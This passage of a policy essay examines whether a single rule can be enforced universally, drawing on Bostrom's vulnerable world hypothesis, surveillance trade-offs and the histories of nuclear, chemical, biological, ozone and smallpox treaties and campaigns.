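Lasting is perhaps the hardest condition for an enforcer to meet, because Hart's argument about the Vegans applies to it too. Its outposts would be thousands of light years apart, and all of them would have to keep the same purpose for as long as the rule mattered. Forgan notes that a clique that takes its treaties seriously may drop them as its membership changes. Enforcement helps greatly because only one party has to stay constant instead of thousands, but that party could still abandon the rule.

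### Uniform behaviour without a shared choice

Hart's objection is strongest if civilizations decide independently. Something that constrained all of them at once could make them behave alike without any agreement. One candidate is the gamma-ray burst, a huge explosion that might cause mass extinctions across a large part of the Galaxy. *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (Annis, 1999) suggests that the Galaxy is only now changing from having no intelligent life to being full of it. In that case, the lack of visitors is not evidence of restraint, because hardly any civilizations have been able to come. But Forgan doubts that bursts could synchronize the whole Galaxy, since each sterilizes planets only within several thousand light years.

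Every civilization may also give up expansion because it is too expensive or too damaging. This could explain the absence of colonies, but it hardly explains the absence of messages, which cost far less. Shkurko considers a related limit, that no society can plan projects lasting thousands of years, but doubts that it would hold everywhere as such projects became cheaper. Sotos's model, in which each civilization eventually produces someone who destroys it, also requires no agreement, though the destruction still has to happen separately in each one.

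Others try to make the shared choice easier to explain. Amri Wandel suggests that if civilizations are interested only in technological societies, they need to have hidden from us for only a few thousand years, or even a few hundred. That leaves much less time for anyone to change their mind, but a single dissenting group could still break the silence. Ball argues that contact benefits neither side, which would give every civilization the same reason to stay silent, but only those that value human discovery as Ball does would accept the argument.

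Physical constraints survive Hart's objection better than preferences do, because they also bind those who want to break the rule. The scarcity of fissile material has worked this way on Earth.

The silence cannot show whether unanimous restraint is possible, because the galaxy may have no other life in it. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, an essay by a coauthor of the paper of the same name, argues that the Fermi question looks like a paradox only to people who are overconfident about how common life is. Even with the optimistic estimates in the literature, there is a large probability of little or no alien life.

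### Where the comparison with Earth fails

A radio signal can reach the far side of the Earth in less than a tenth of a second. Governments exist at the same time, know about one another and can negotiate before anybody acts. The delays and extinctions that split Forgan's galaxy into cliques have no counterpart on Earth, so the simulations are not evidence that a worldwide rule must fail. States do have conflicting norms, but for political reasons that the model leaves out.

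The three conditions still apply on Earth, but on a much shorter timescale. An enforcer must be able to act before the capability spreads, reach everyone, even a secret laboratory in a country that would rather keep inspectors out, and last through changes of government. Whether a world authority should have such power is a separate question.

Fast communication also spreads dangerous knowledge as quickly as it spreads a rule, as happened when Joliot's team published in 1939.

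## The argument for one universal restriction, premise by premise

An authority that could enforce one rule on everybody would be more powerful than any government today. The argument for giving someone that power has six premises:

1. One act, or a few, could cause a catastrophe.
2. Some capable actor will eventually perform the act unless something stops them.
3. Defences will not keep the harm to a tolerable level.
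4. A restriction that binds only some capable actors leaves too much risk.
5. Authorities can enforce a restriction that binds all of them.
6. The costs of doing so, including the danger of abuse, are smaller than the harm averted.

If all six premises are true, the world should adopt a universal restriction on the act. The argument doesn't require certainty about them. Suppose each of the first four has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is then about 24 per cent, and that chance of losing civilization could justify a very large expense. But anyone weighing that expense has to use the 24 per cent figure instead of treating the catastrophe as certain.

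### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom makes a similar argument about technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis states that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and governments have a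 wide range of motives, including self-interest and, in a few cases, a wish to destroy.

Civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true, because the world could change these conditions. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He sees a continuum of positions between the two.

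In a later essay, *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but could not end humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen believes bioengineering has now plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller actors.

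### Four routes to safety

Bostrom considers four ways out: halting technological development, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance.

Halting all development would require people nearly everywhere to stop inventing. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He considers it more sensible to halt particular lines of work. His example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make weapons material easier to produce in a small plant. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk. He recommends "differential technological development", or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

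The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, had already warned that the Earth was becoming too small and too poorly organized for the technology people were developing. But he did not think prohibition could solve the problem, because the parts of science are so intertwined that suppressing one dangerous technology would in the long run mean suppressing all progress. Officials had managed to keep military science secret for perhaps five years at a time, and he expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten. He also thought a ban on invention was contrary to the whole spirit of the industrial age, and believed people would accept one only after the disasters they feared had happened. He thought safety could come only from a long series of small, correct decisions.

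Von Neumann was probably too pessimistic about partial control. Nielsen points out that at least two people worked out plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons in the 1970s, yet the nuclear powers still control fissile material fairly well. But von Neumann was writing about bans on invention, not controls on materials. The economist Matt Clancy (2024) argues in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that even if von Neumann was right that the gains last only a few years, those years could be valuable now, because advanced AI might soon transform society and perhaps provide new defences.

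A selective ban also requires someone to know which inventions are dangerous. Ćirković criticizes Bostrom for treating discovery as nearly random and proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a mechanic, who can know which parts of a car are likely to fail without knowing every part. He admits that a comprehensive map is a long way off. A good map would also be dangerous to publish, because attackers could use it to decide where to look. Bostrom makes the same point about risk assessment in general.

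Changing people's motives does little where many people can act, for the reasons given earlier about halving the apocalyptic residual. The remaining options are policing, which can stop a lone attacker but not a government planning a first strike, and global governance, which can bind governments. Bostrom thinks the two together would protect against most vulnerabilities.

### Could one or a few acts cause a catastrophe?

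In the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. Nobody has shown him a data series with such a trend, though many people in the technology industry say that guns, germs, planes and hacking let ever fewer people do ever more damage. The post quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. It also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that an index of how lethal weapons are in theory rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an assault rifle is about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

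Hanson is right about the evidence, but a past trend is a poor guide to a sudden discovery. For example, Admiral William Leahy, the American military chief of staff and an expert on explosives, declared that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen calculates that the energy released by a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at ordinary electricity prices. Since energy accounts for little of a nuclear weapon's cost, a simpler way of releasing it, if one existed, could make these weapons very cheap.

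Nielsen argues that a simple recipe for disaster could exist even if nobody and nothing has stumbled on it so far. Chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the science can search in the right place. He imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a chemist with a spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example shows only that a civilization could be in such danger without suspecting it.

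Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every unlikely disaster that calls for more government, someone can imagine another that calls for less. This objection is strong against a general appeal to unknown inventions but weaker against engineered disease, for which there are at least forecasts. Clancy reports a tournament in which 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated such risks and revised their estimates. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that, by 2100, a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years. The median specialist gave 10.25 per cent. The 1 per cent threshold in these forecasts is far below the 15 per cent death toll that Bostrom counts as devastation.

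### Will some capable actor perform the act?

Hardly anyone wants to destroy civilization, and it has survived decades of dangerous technologies. But the rarity of this motive is reassuring only while few actors are able to act on it, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Bostrom also notes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks both would probably have used them.

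The word "eventually" makes this premise easier to defend than it should be. Almost any constant risk leads to disaster in the long run, but a government deciding whether to monitor its whole population needs to know the risk over the next few decades. Over that period, the premise is very plausible for a technique that millions could use. For a technique that only a dozen laboratories could use, its plausibility depends on the staff, their safety record and what they stand to gain.

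### Will defences be enough?

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticizes Bostrom from the opposite direction to most people who fear new technology. In the online discussion of the essay, its author argues that very good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could deal with an engineered virus without surveillance.

One critic there replied that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered, and that the protection may have to work everywhere all the time, while an attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place. The author answered that relative cost matters most. If it costs an attacker $5 to infect each person, a vaccine at $1 a dose might be cheap enough.

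Both are right, but about different technologies. Bostrom defines a black ball as something that devastates civilization by default, so ordinary defences fail against it by definition. The definition cannot show that any real technology is a black ball. A society that spends enough on protection may also turn a black ball into a grey one, just as fire codes and alarms contain fires without controls on matches.

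### Would a partial restriction leave too much risk?

People often argue about a ban without considering how many people could cheat and how soon. Some argue for doing nothing, because someone will always cheat and a ban would therefore be useless. Others argue for doing everything possible, because one cheat is enough to make anything short of total control useless.

Suppose 1,000 capable actors each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The table below compares the risk with and without a ban.

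| Situation | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 63% | over 99.99% |
| Ban stops 90% of actors | 9.5% | 63% |
| Ban stops 99% of actors | 1% | 9.5% |
| Ban stops 90% of actors, but the other 10% account for half the original risk | 39% | 99% |

A ban that one actor in ten evades is still substantially useful over ten years. Over a century, it leaves a more than even chance of disaster, so the demand for tighter control has some force if the danger is permanent. The last row describes a more realistic ban, where the first people to obey are law-abiding and were never the most dangerous. The number of people who comply therefore overstates how much the risk has fallen.

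Delay has a similar effect. Suppose nobody can prevent the discovery, but a good defence will be ready in ten years. If all 1,000 actors get the capability now, the risk before the defence arrives is 63 per cent. If a ban keeps it from them for five years, the risk falls to 39 per cent. The ban has no such benefit if it also delays the defence by five years.

Bostrom thinks even a month could matter in some cases. He also replies to scientists who say that somebody else will make the discovery if they don't. If their work makes no difference to when the discovery happens, he argues, it is a waste of money and they should stop for that reason.

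He therefore suggests starting with partial measures in biotechnology, such as tracking important equipment, making suppliers check who their customers are, and protecting whistleblowers better. He warns that these cover only some dangers and may work only for a time. Whether they leave too much risk depends on who can evade them and how long the danger lasts, and the answer may differ between a rare material and a piece of software.

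### Can anyone enforce a rule on everybody?

To illustrate very thorough preventive policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones covering every direction. Software interprets the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the video and can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both people and machines check the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the ways someone could use such a system.

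Bostrom calculates that if the cost of monitoring fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that would come to about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption about how cheap cameras, storage and software might become, and nobody has priced such a system in detail. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

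A government without such a system might try to identify dangerous people before they act. Bostrom imagines a policy of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

His guess that the apocalyptic residual is one person in a million would mean 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Suppose a test catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of everybody else, which would be astonishingly accurate for a test of character. It would flag 7,920 dangerous people and about 800,000 innocent ones, or roughly a hundred innocent people for each dangerous one. It would also miss 80 dangerous people, which is far too many if one is enough to cause the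 catastrophe.

To miss fewer than one person on average, the test would have to catch more than 99.9875 per cent of them. At that rate there is still about a 63 per cent chance that it misses at least one person. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require catching about 99.9999 per cent.

A second test of the same quality could reduce one kind of error but would increase the other. If the police act only when both tests flag a person, the number of innocent people flagged falls from 800,000 to about 80, but the number of dangerous people missed rises to about 160. If they act when either test flags someone, they miss fewer than one dangerous person on average, but flag about 1.6 million innocent people. Both results assume that the tests make independent mistakes, which may be false, because a plotter who knows how to evade one test might well evade the other.

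The Panopticon avoids part of this problem because it is designed to detect dangerous acts instead of dangerous people, and a false alarm can end with a short conversation. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day and each case took an officer 20 minutes, about 33,000 officers could handle the work in eight-hour shifts. Bostrom also mentions a milder policy of restricting suspects' access to certain equipment, which would harm innocent people much less than prison.

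But the system could still miss attackers. It works only if preparing the attack takes long enough for the police to arrive and looks different from legitimate work. Somebody assembling a bomb from glass and a battery might be noticed, but a virologist making a weapon may take many of the same steps as one making a vaccine.

#### Getting every state to take part

Von Neumann raised a further difficulty in 1955. A ban on a technology with military uses rewards whoever breaks it, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. He thought an authority capable of this would have to be so far-reaching and so perfect that it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems.

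That seems right for a general ban on dangerous technology, which would need an authority with access to every military laboratory. A narrower rule requires less of governments. Two rivals who distrust each other on nearly everything may still both prefer that nobody has a certain weapon, if each can see whether the other is building it. Bostrom is not very hopeful about the hardest cases. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and the weapons cost more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

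Speed is another problem, because building a reliable surveillance system would take many years and the world might have only days or even hours to react to a new danger. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result one week and a blogger explaining the next how anyone could use it for mass destruction. So governments might have to build the system beforehand and leave most of it switched off. A future dictator could then use it too, and Bostrom himself calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

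### Are the costs smaller than the harm?

Bostrom leaves this question open. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives some reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But he says almost nothing about the disadvantages, because he considers them well known, and he doesn't judge the overall balance. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, participants complained that critics often read him as recommending the Panopticon. The essayist pointed to the policy summary in Bostrom's paper, which says that a general ability to deal with dangerous inventions would require real-time worldwide surveillance. Someone can accept that safety would require this surveillance and still think its disadvantages outweigh its benefits.

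Hanson accepts that Bostrom may concentrate on overlooked benefits of governance, but wants people to look equally hard for overlooked dangers. He also thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the policy response to warnings about nanotechnology.

Suppose that, over a century, a universal restriction would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent, and that a lasting world tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. Leaving other costs aside, the restriction is worthwhile if it raises the chance of such a tyranny by less than 16 percentage points. If the restriction instead lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1 to 0.2 per cent, the limit is 1.6 points. Nobody can estimate the chance of world tyranny closely enough to be confident of the answer in the second case, and many people would dispute the answer in the first.

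#### Tyranny and capture

Bostrom lists several ways the power to stop a doomsday attack could also do harm. Despots could use it to prevent rebellion. An intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives, whom anonymity now partly protects. People who know that everything they say is recorded may stop saying anything controversial.

Capture is worse when the authority is global. People can flee a national dictatorship, and other countries can show that a different system works better. If an ideology or special interest took over a world government, it might forbid the experiments that could reveal its mistakes. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* adds that a captured authority might not provide the promised safety. A government with total surveillance does not need to stop pandemics to remain rich and powerful, and might create one to keep its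 position.

Bostrom replies that the authority would need to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns and settle only disputes that could devastate civilization. He adds that its designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use of its powers, and could limit officials to the information they need. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might keep frightened governments from building a worse one after an attack.

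The proposed limit on the authority's purpose is hard to enforce, because a camera that can record someone making a pathogen can also record someone printing a leaflet. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials obeyed the law for many years, the cameras would be hard to remove and available to the first government willing to misuse them. For the same reason, one critic's suggestion that strong surveillance could last only through an unusually dangerous period depends on officials giving up a power they have the means to keep.

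Nielsen hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people's liberties through technical design as well as law, so that the safeguards would not depend on trusting officials. Some kinds of encryption, for example, could let a supplier check a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences without learning what the customer ordered. Similar methods could let an inspector verify a nuclear warhead without seeing its design. Nielsen concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system this way, and until somebody does, he regards any trusted authority as a single point of failure.

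#### Errors that apply everywhere

An honest authority can also be wrong. Suppose twenty countries decide independently whether to allow a useful vaccine technique, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly banning it. At least one will almost certainly allow it, and the others can learn from the results. A single authority with the same judgement would have a 10 per cent chance of banning it everywhere, and then nobody would find out how useful it was.

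If the technique is disastrous, the unilateralist's curse reverses this advantage, because the most optimistic of the twenty countries decides for the rest. A single decision for all countries is therefore safer when wrongly permitting a technique would be fatal, but worse when wrongly banning it would do more harm. Regulators have to decide which case applies without yet knowing which one does.

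#### Losing protective research

A ban can also stop work that would have made the ban unnecessary. Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques lay so close together that nobody could "separate the lions from the lambs", and that the most useful were often the most destabilizing. Gene therapy is a modern example. Nielsen explains that doctors treat spinal muscular atrophy, a severe genetic disease, by using a modified virus to carry a therapy into the patient's cells. Researchers want such viruses to infect human cells and escape the immune system, as would somebody making a weapon.

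Clancy has tried to estimate the value of speeding up or slowing down science as a whole. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If civilization is not at risk, new dangers from science would have to kill an extra 0.15 per cent of the population each year, or about 12 million people, to outweigh the benefits. The tournament's forecasts are well below that.

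The possibility that civilization ends changes the result. Clancy finds that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. On the specialists' figures, accelerating science is not worthwhile in one version of the model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, the future would have to be worth vastly more to reach the same conclusion.

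These figures concern science in general, and a ban on a few experiments would lose only a small part of the benefit. It would also need a less dangerous authority. Inspectors have to watch only a limited number of plants and suppliers to keep people from enriching uranium, whereas the police would have to watch everyone to keep people from combining glass, metal and batteries.

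## How universal rules have been adopted and kept

Governments have tried several times to bind the whole world to one rule. Some of these rules never took effect, and people secretly broke several of those that did.

### When 44 states must all agree

Suppose a treaty takes effect only after 44 states have ratified it, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying. The chance that the treaty takes effect is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. Raising that to 50 per cent would require each state to be 98.4 per cent likely to ratify. If any 40 of the 44 were enough, the treaty would have a 93 per cent chance of taking effect, even with each state still only 95 per cent likely to ratify.

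The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has this requirement. It forbids all nuclear explosions, and under the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each member must also prevent them anywhere under its control. An annex names 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test, so the negotiators required all 44 states to ratify the treaty before it could take effect.

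The negotiating conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block the treaty text by objecting. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it by 158 votes to 3. The vote allowed the treaty to be opened for signature, but each state could still refuse to ratify it.

When Tonga ratified the nuclear test ban treaty in July 2026, the total reached 179 ratifications and 188 signatures, as Persico (2026) reports in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*. The treaty still has no legal force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

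The calculation wrongly treats the 44 decisions as independent. If the states formed ten blocs that each decided as one, the chance of success would rise from 10 to 60 per cent. But states that watch each other can also all wait for another to ratify first. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has shown no wish to ratify before the United States does, and Pakistan has long tied its position to India's. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organization, wants China, Russia and the United States to ratify together.

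### Why nuclear tests became rare anyway

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, and fewer than a dozen in the thirty years since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and since then only North Korea has tested openly, six times. Almost all countries now refrain from testing, even though not all of them have agreed to the treaty.

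One reason is that a test is hard to hide. The treaty's organization already runs a worldwide network that detects shock waves and samples the air for radioactive particles. It picked up North Korea's first test in 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton. Another reason is that the established powers give up little. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by 1992, and it now maintains its warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. A new round of tests would probably help its rivals more, since they have less data.

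Each power also expects the others to follow if it tests. This supports restraint while each believes the others are complying, but restraint could end quickly if that belief failed. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests and said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first. In his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said the United States had taken no active steps towards a test by September 2026, but he believed the White House was still considering one.

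The accusations concern very small explosions, which the network might miss. Inspectors could visit a suspected site if the treaty were in force, but they have no right to do so now. Kimball therefore wants the nuclear powers to let each other observe their experiments voluntarily. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems also threaten the monitoring.

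### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them. No later attempt to control them has had to deal with so few capable actors. On 14 June that year, the American financier Bernard Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*).

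Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, beginning with the uranium mines. It would send inspectors everywhere and license safer activities to national governments. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

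The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then discuss controls. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and given up its bomb project while the United States was still armed. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have given up its bombs with no way to check that nobody else was building one.

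The veto was the other obstacle, because most UN members at the time sided with the United States and the Soviet government expected to lose any vote on punishment. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go further without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether any plan could have succeeded, since Stalin was already determined to have the bomb. Lewis-Jones argues that measures to protect humanity depend on states seeing them as part of their own national security. Stalin evidently thought a Soviet bomb would protect his country better than an authority he expected Americans to dominate.

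### How the Montreal Protocol won over holdouts

Negotiators can let a treaty take effect with fewer ratifications, but it may then leave out the states that matter. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) needed only 50 and took effect in January 2021, yet no nuclear-armed state has joined. It has also spread slowly among other countries. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) shows the treaty's ratifications falling behind those of the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction after about three and a half years.

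The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer, avoided both problems. It needed only eleven ratifications, so no small country could block it. The countries that ratified also had to account for at least two-thirds of world consumption of these gases, so it could not take effect without the main users.

Members then had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later to stop selling to them. Suppose staying out saves a country $10 million a year but costs it $1 million in lost trade for every country that has joined. The country does better outside if there are five members but inside if there are twenty, and by joining it makes staying out more expensive for the next country. Under a rule that needs everyone at the start, by contrast, each holdout gains bargaining power as the others sign.

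Poorer countries objected that rich ones had caused the damage and were now asking them to buy costlier substitutes. In 1990 the members gave poorer countries extra time and created a fund to cover their additional costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty.

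The trade measures worked partly because chemical companies were already developing substitutes. Without them, the early members might have hesitated to cut themselves off from suppliers, and the payments would have been far larger.

### Nuclear weapons and the right to leave

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Nearly every state has joined, but the treaty is not a universal restriction, because five states that already had the bomb may keep it for the time being in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

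In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. American security guarantees, the cost of a bomb and the difficulty of getting fissile material also limited the spread.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear centre during the 1980s but missed a secret programme to enrich uranium at undeclared sites. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive searches. The agency later wrote a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

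Inspectors detected North Korea's violation, but enforcement failed. In 1992 the agency's chemists found that North Korean plutonium did not match the government's account of how it had made it. Years of bargaining followed, which produced a deal to freeze the program in return for fuel and the promise of new reactors. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It has kept its weapons despite the UN sanctions imposed since then.

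A state may lawfully withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The test-ban treaty has a similar clause with six months' notice, according to the Peace and Health Blog (2026). States might never have joined without such a clause, but it lets a government accept inspection while it acquires the technology and leave once it is ready to build a weapon.

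In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant that Iran had not declared. Sanctions followed, then a 2015 agreement that the United States left in 2018, and then Israeli and American air strikes in 2025. Another war with Iran was under way when governments met to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026. Trump called the war necessary to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

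### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Its drafters thought that germ weapons were of little military use and that checking for them would be nearly impossible, since the same equipment can also make vaccines.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal charge of the treaty. At about the same time, it created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that secretly developed weapons. Biopreparat and its military counterparts came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but outsiders could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found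 the official story plausible.

Proof came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, and American and Russian researchers later showed that the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Russia agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but these ended within a few years, and foreign inspectors never saw Russia's main military laboratories. Nobody punished the Soviet Union or Russia for the violation.

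Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Because the treaty had no inspections, honest members had no good way to correct that belief. Negotiators spent years on a system of visits and declarations, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats.

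### Syria's chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states and a team of inspectors. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. It is hard to think of another case in which states gave up so much of a weapon they already had.

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by August 2013, when rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. UN investigators confirmed that sarin had been used, the United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped to broker a deal. Years of diplomacy had failed to bring Syria into the treaty, but under the threat of force it joined within weeks and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

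But Syria had kept some back. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the treaty's organization held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia then vetoed renewing the investigators' mandate. The treaty's members voted to create a new team that Russia could not veto, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States fired missiles at Syrian bases in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. None of this produced a full declaration, which became possible only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024 and the new authorities invited inspectors in.

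### The missing CFC-11

The world was supposed to stop making CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, so scientists expected emissions to decline gradually. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount in the air had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. The simplest explanation was that somebody was making about 13,000 tonnes more of it a year.

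Air-monitoring stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island recorded spikes in CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China. In 2019 researchers attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to that region, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Journalists and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, had visited Chinese foam makers, several of whom said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The source of the rest of the increase is less certain because few stations are placed to detect emissions from many other parts of the world.

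China inspected factories, closed illegal producers and tightened its monitoring. By 2019 emissions from eastern China and from the world as a whole had fallen back to about their levels before the increase. The violation had lasted more than five years, but scientists expected that, if it did not resume, it would delay the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly.

China's government had good reason to cooperate. It gained nothing from the illegal foam, it had taken money from the fund to end CFC production, and the violators were small companies it could act against. In Syria, the violator was the government itself, and it had an ally with a veto.

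### Smallpox, where every country succeeded

In 1966 the World Health Organization's assembly approved the budget for an intensified campaign against smallpox with two votes to spare. The disease was then spreading within about 31 countries, and if any one of them had failed to eliminate it, it could have spread back to the rest. If each country had been limited to one attempt with a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all 31 would succeed would have been 20 per cent.

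But a country that failed could try again. If each had only a 50 per cent chance of success in any year and kept trying, the chance that all 31 had succeeded after ten years would be 97 per cent, ignoring reinfection from abroad. Restraint lacks this advantage because someone who could release a disease has to refrain every year, whereas a country needs to eliminate it only once.

It also helped that smallpox left a visible rash, had no animal host, and hardly ever spread from people without symptoms. Vaccinators could find each case and vaccinate the people around it instead of having to reach everybody. Governments that lacked money or staff got them from abroad. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, even though, according to Alibek, it was also stockpiling smallpox as a weapon. Some vaccinators in South Asia used force against people who refused.

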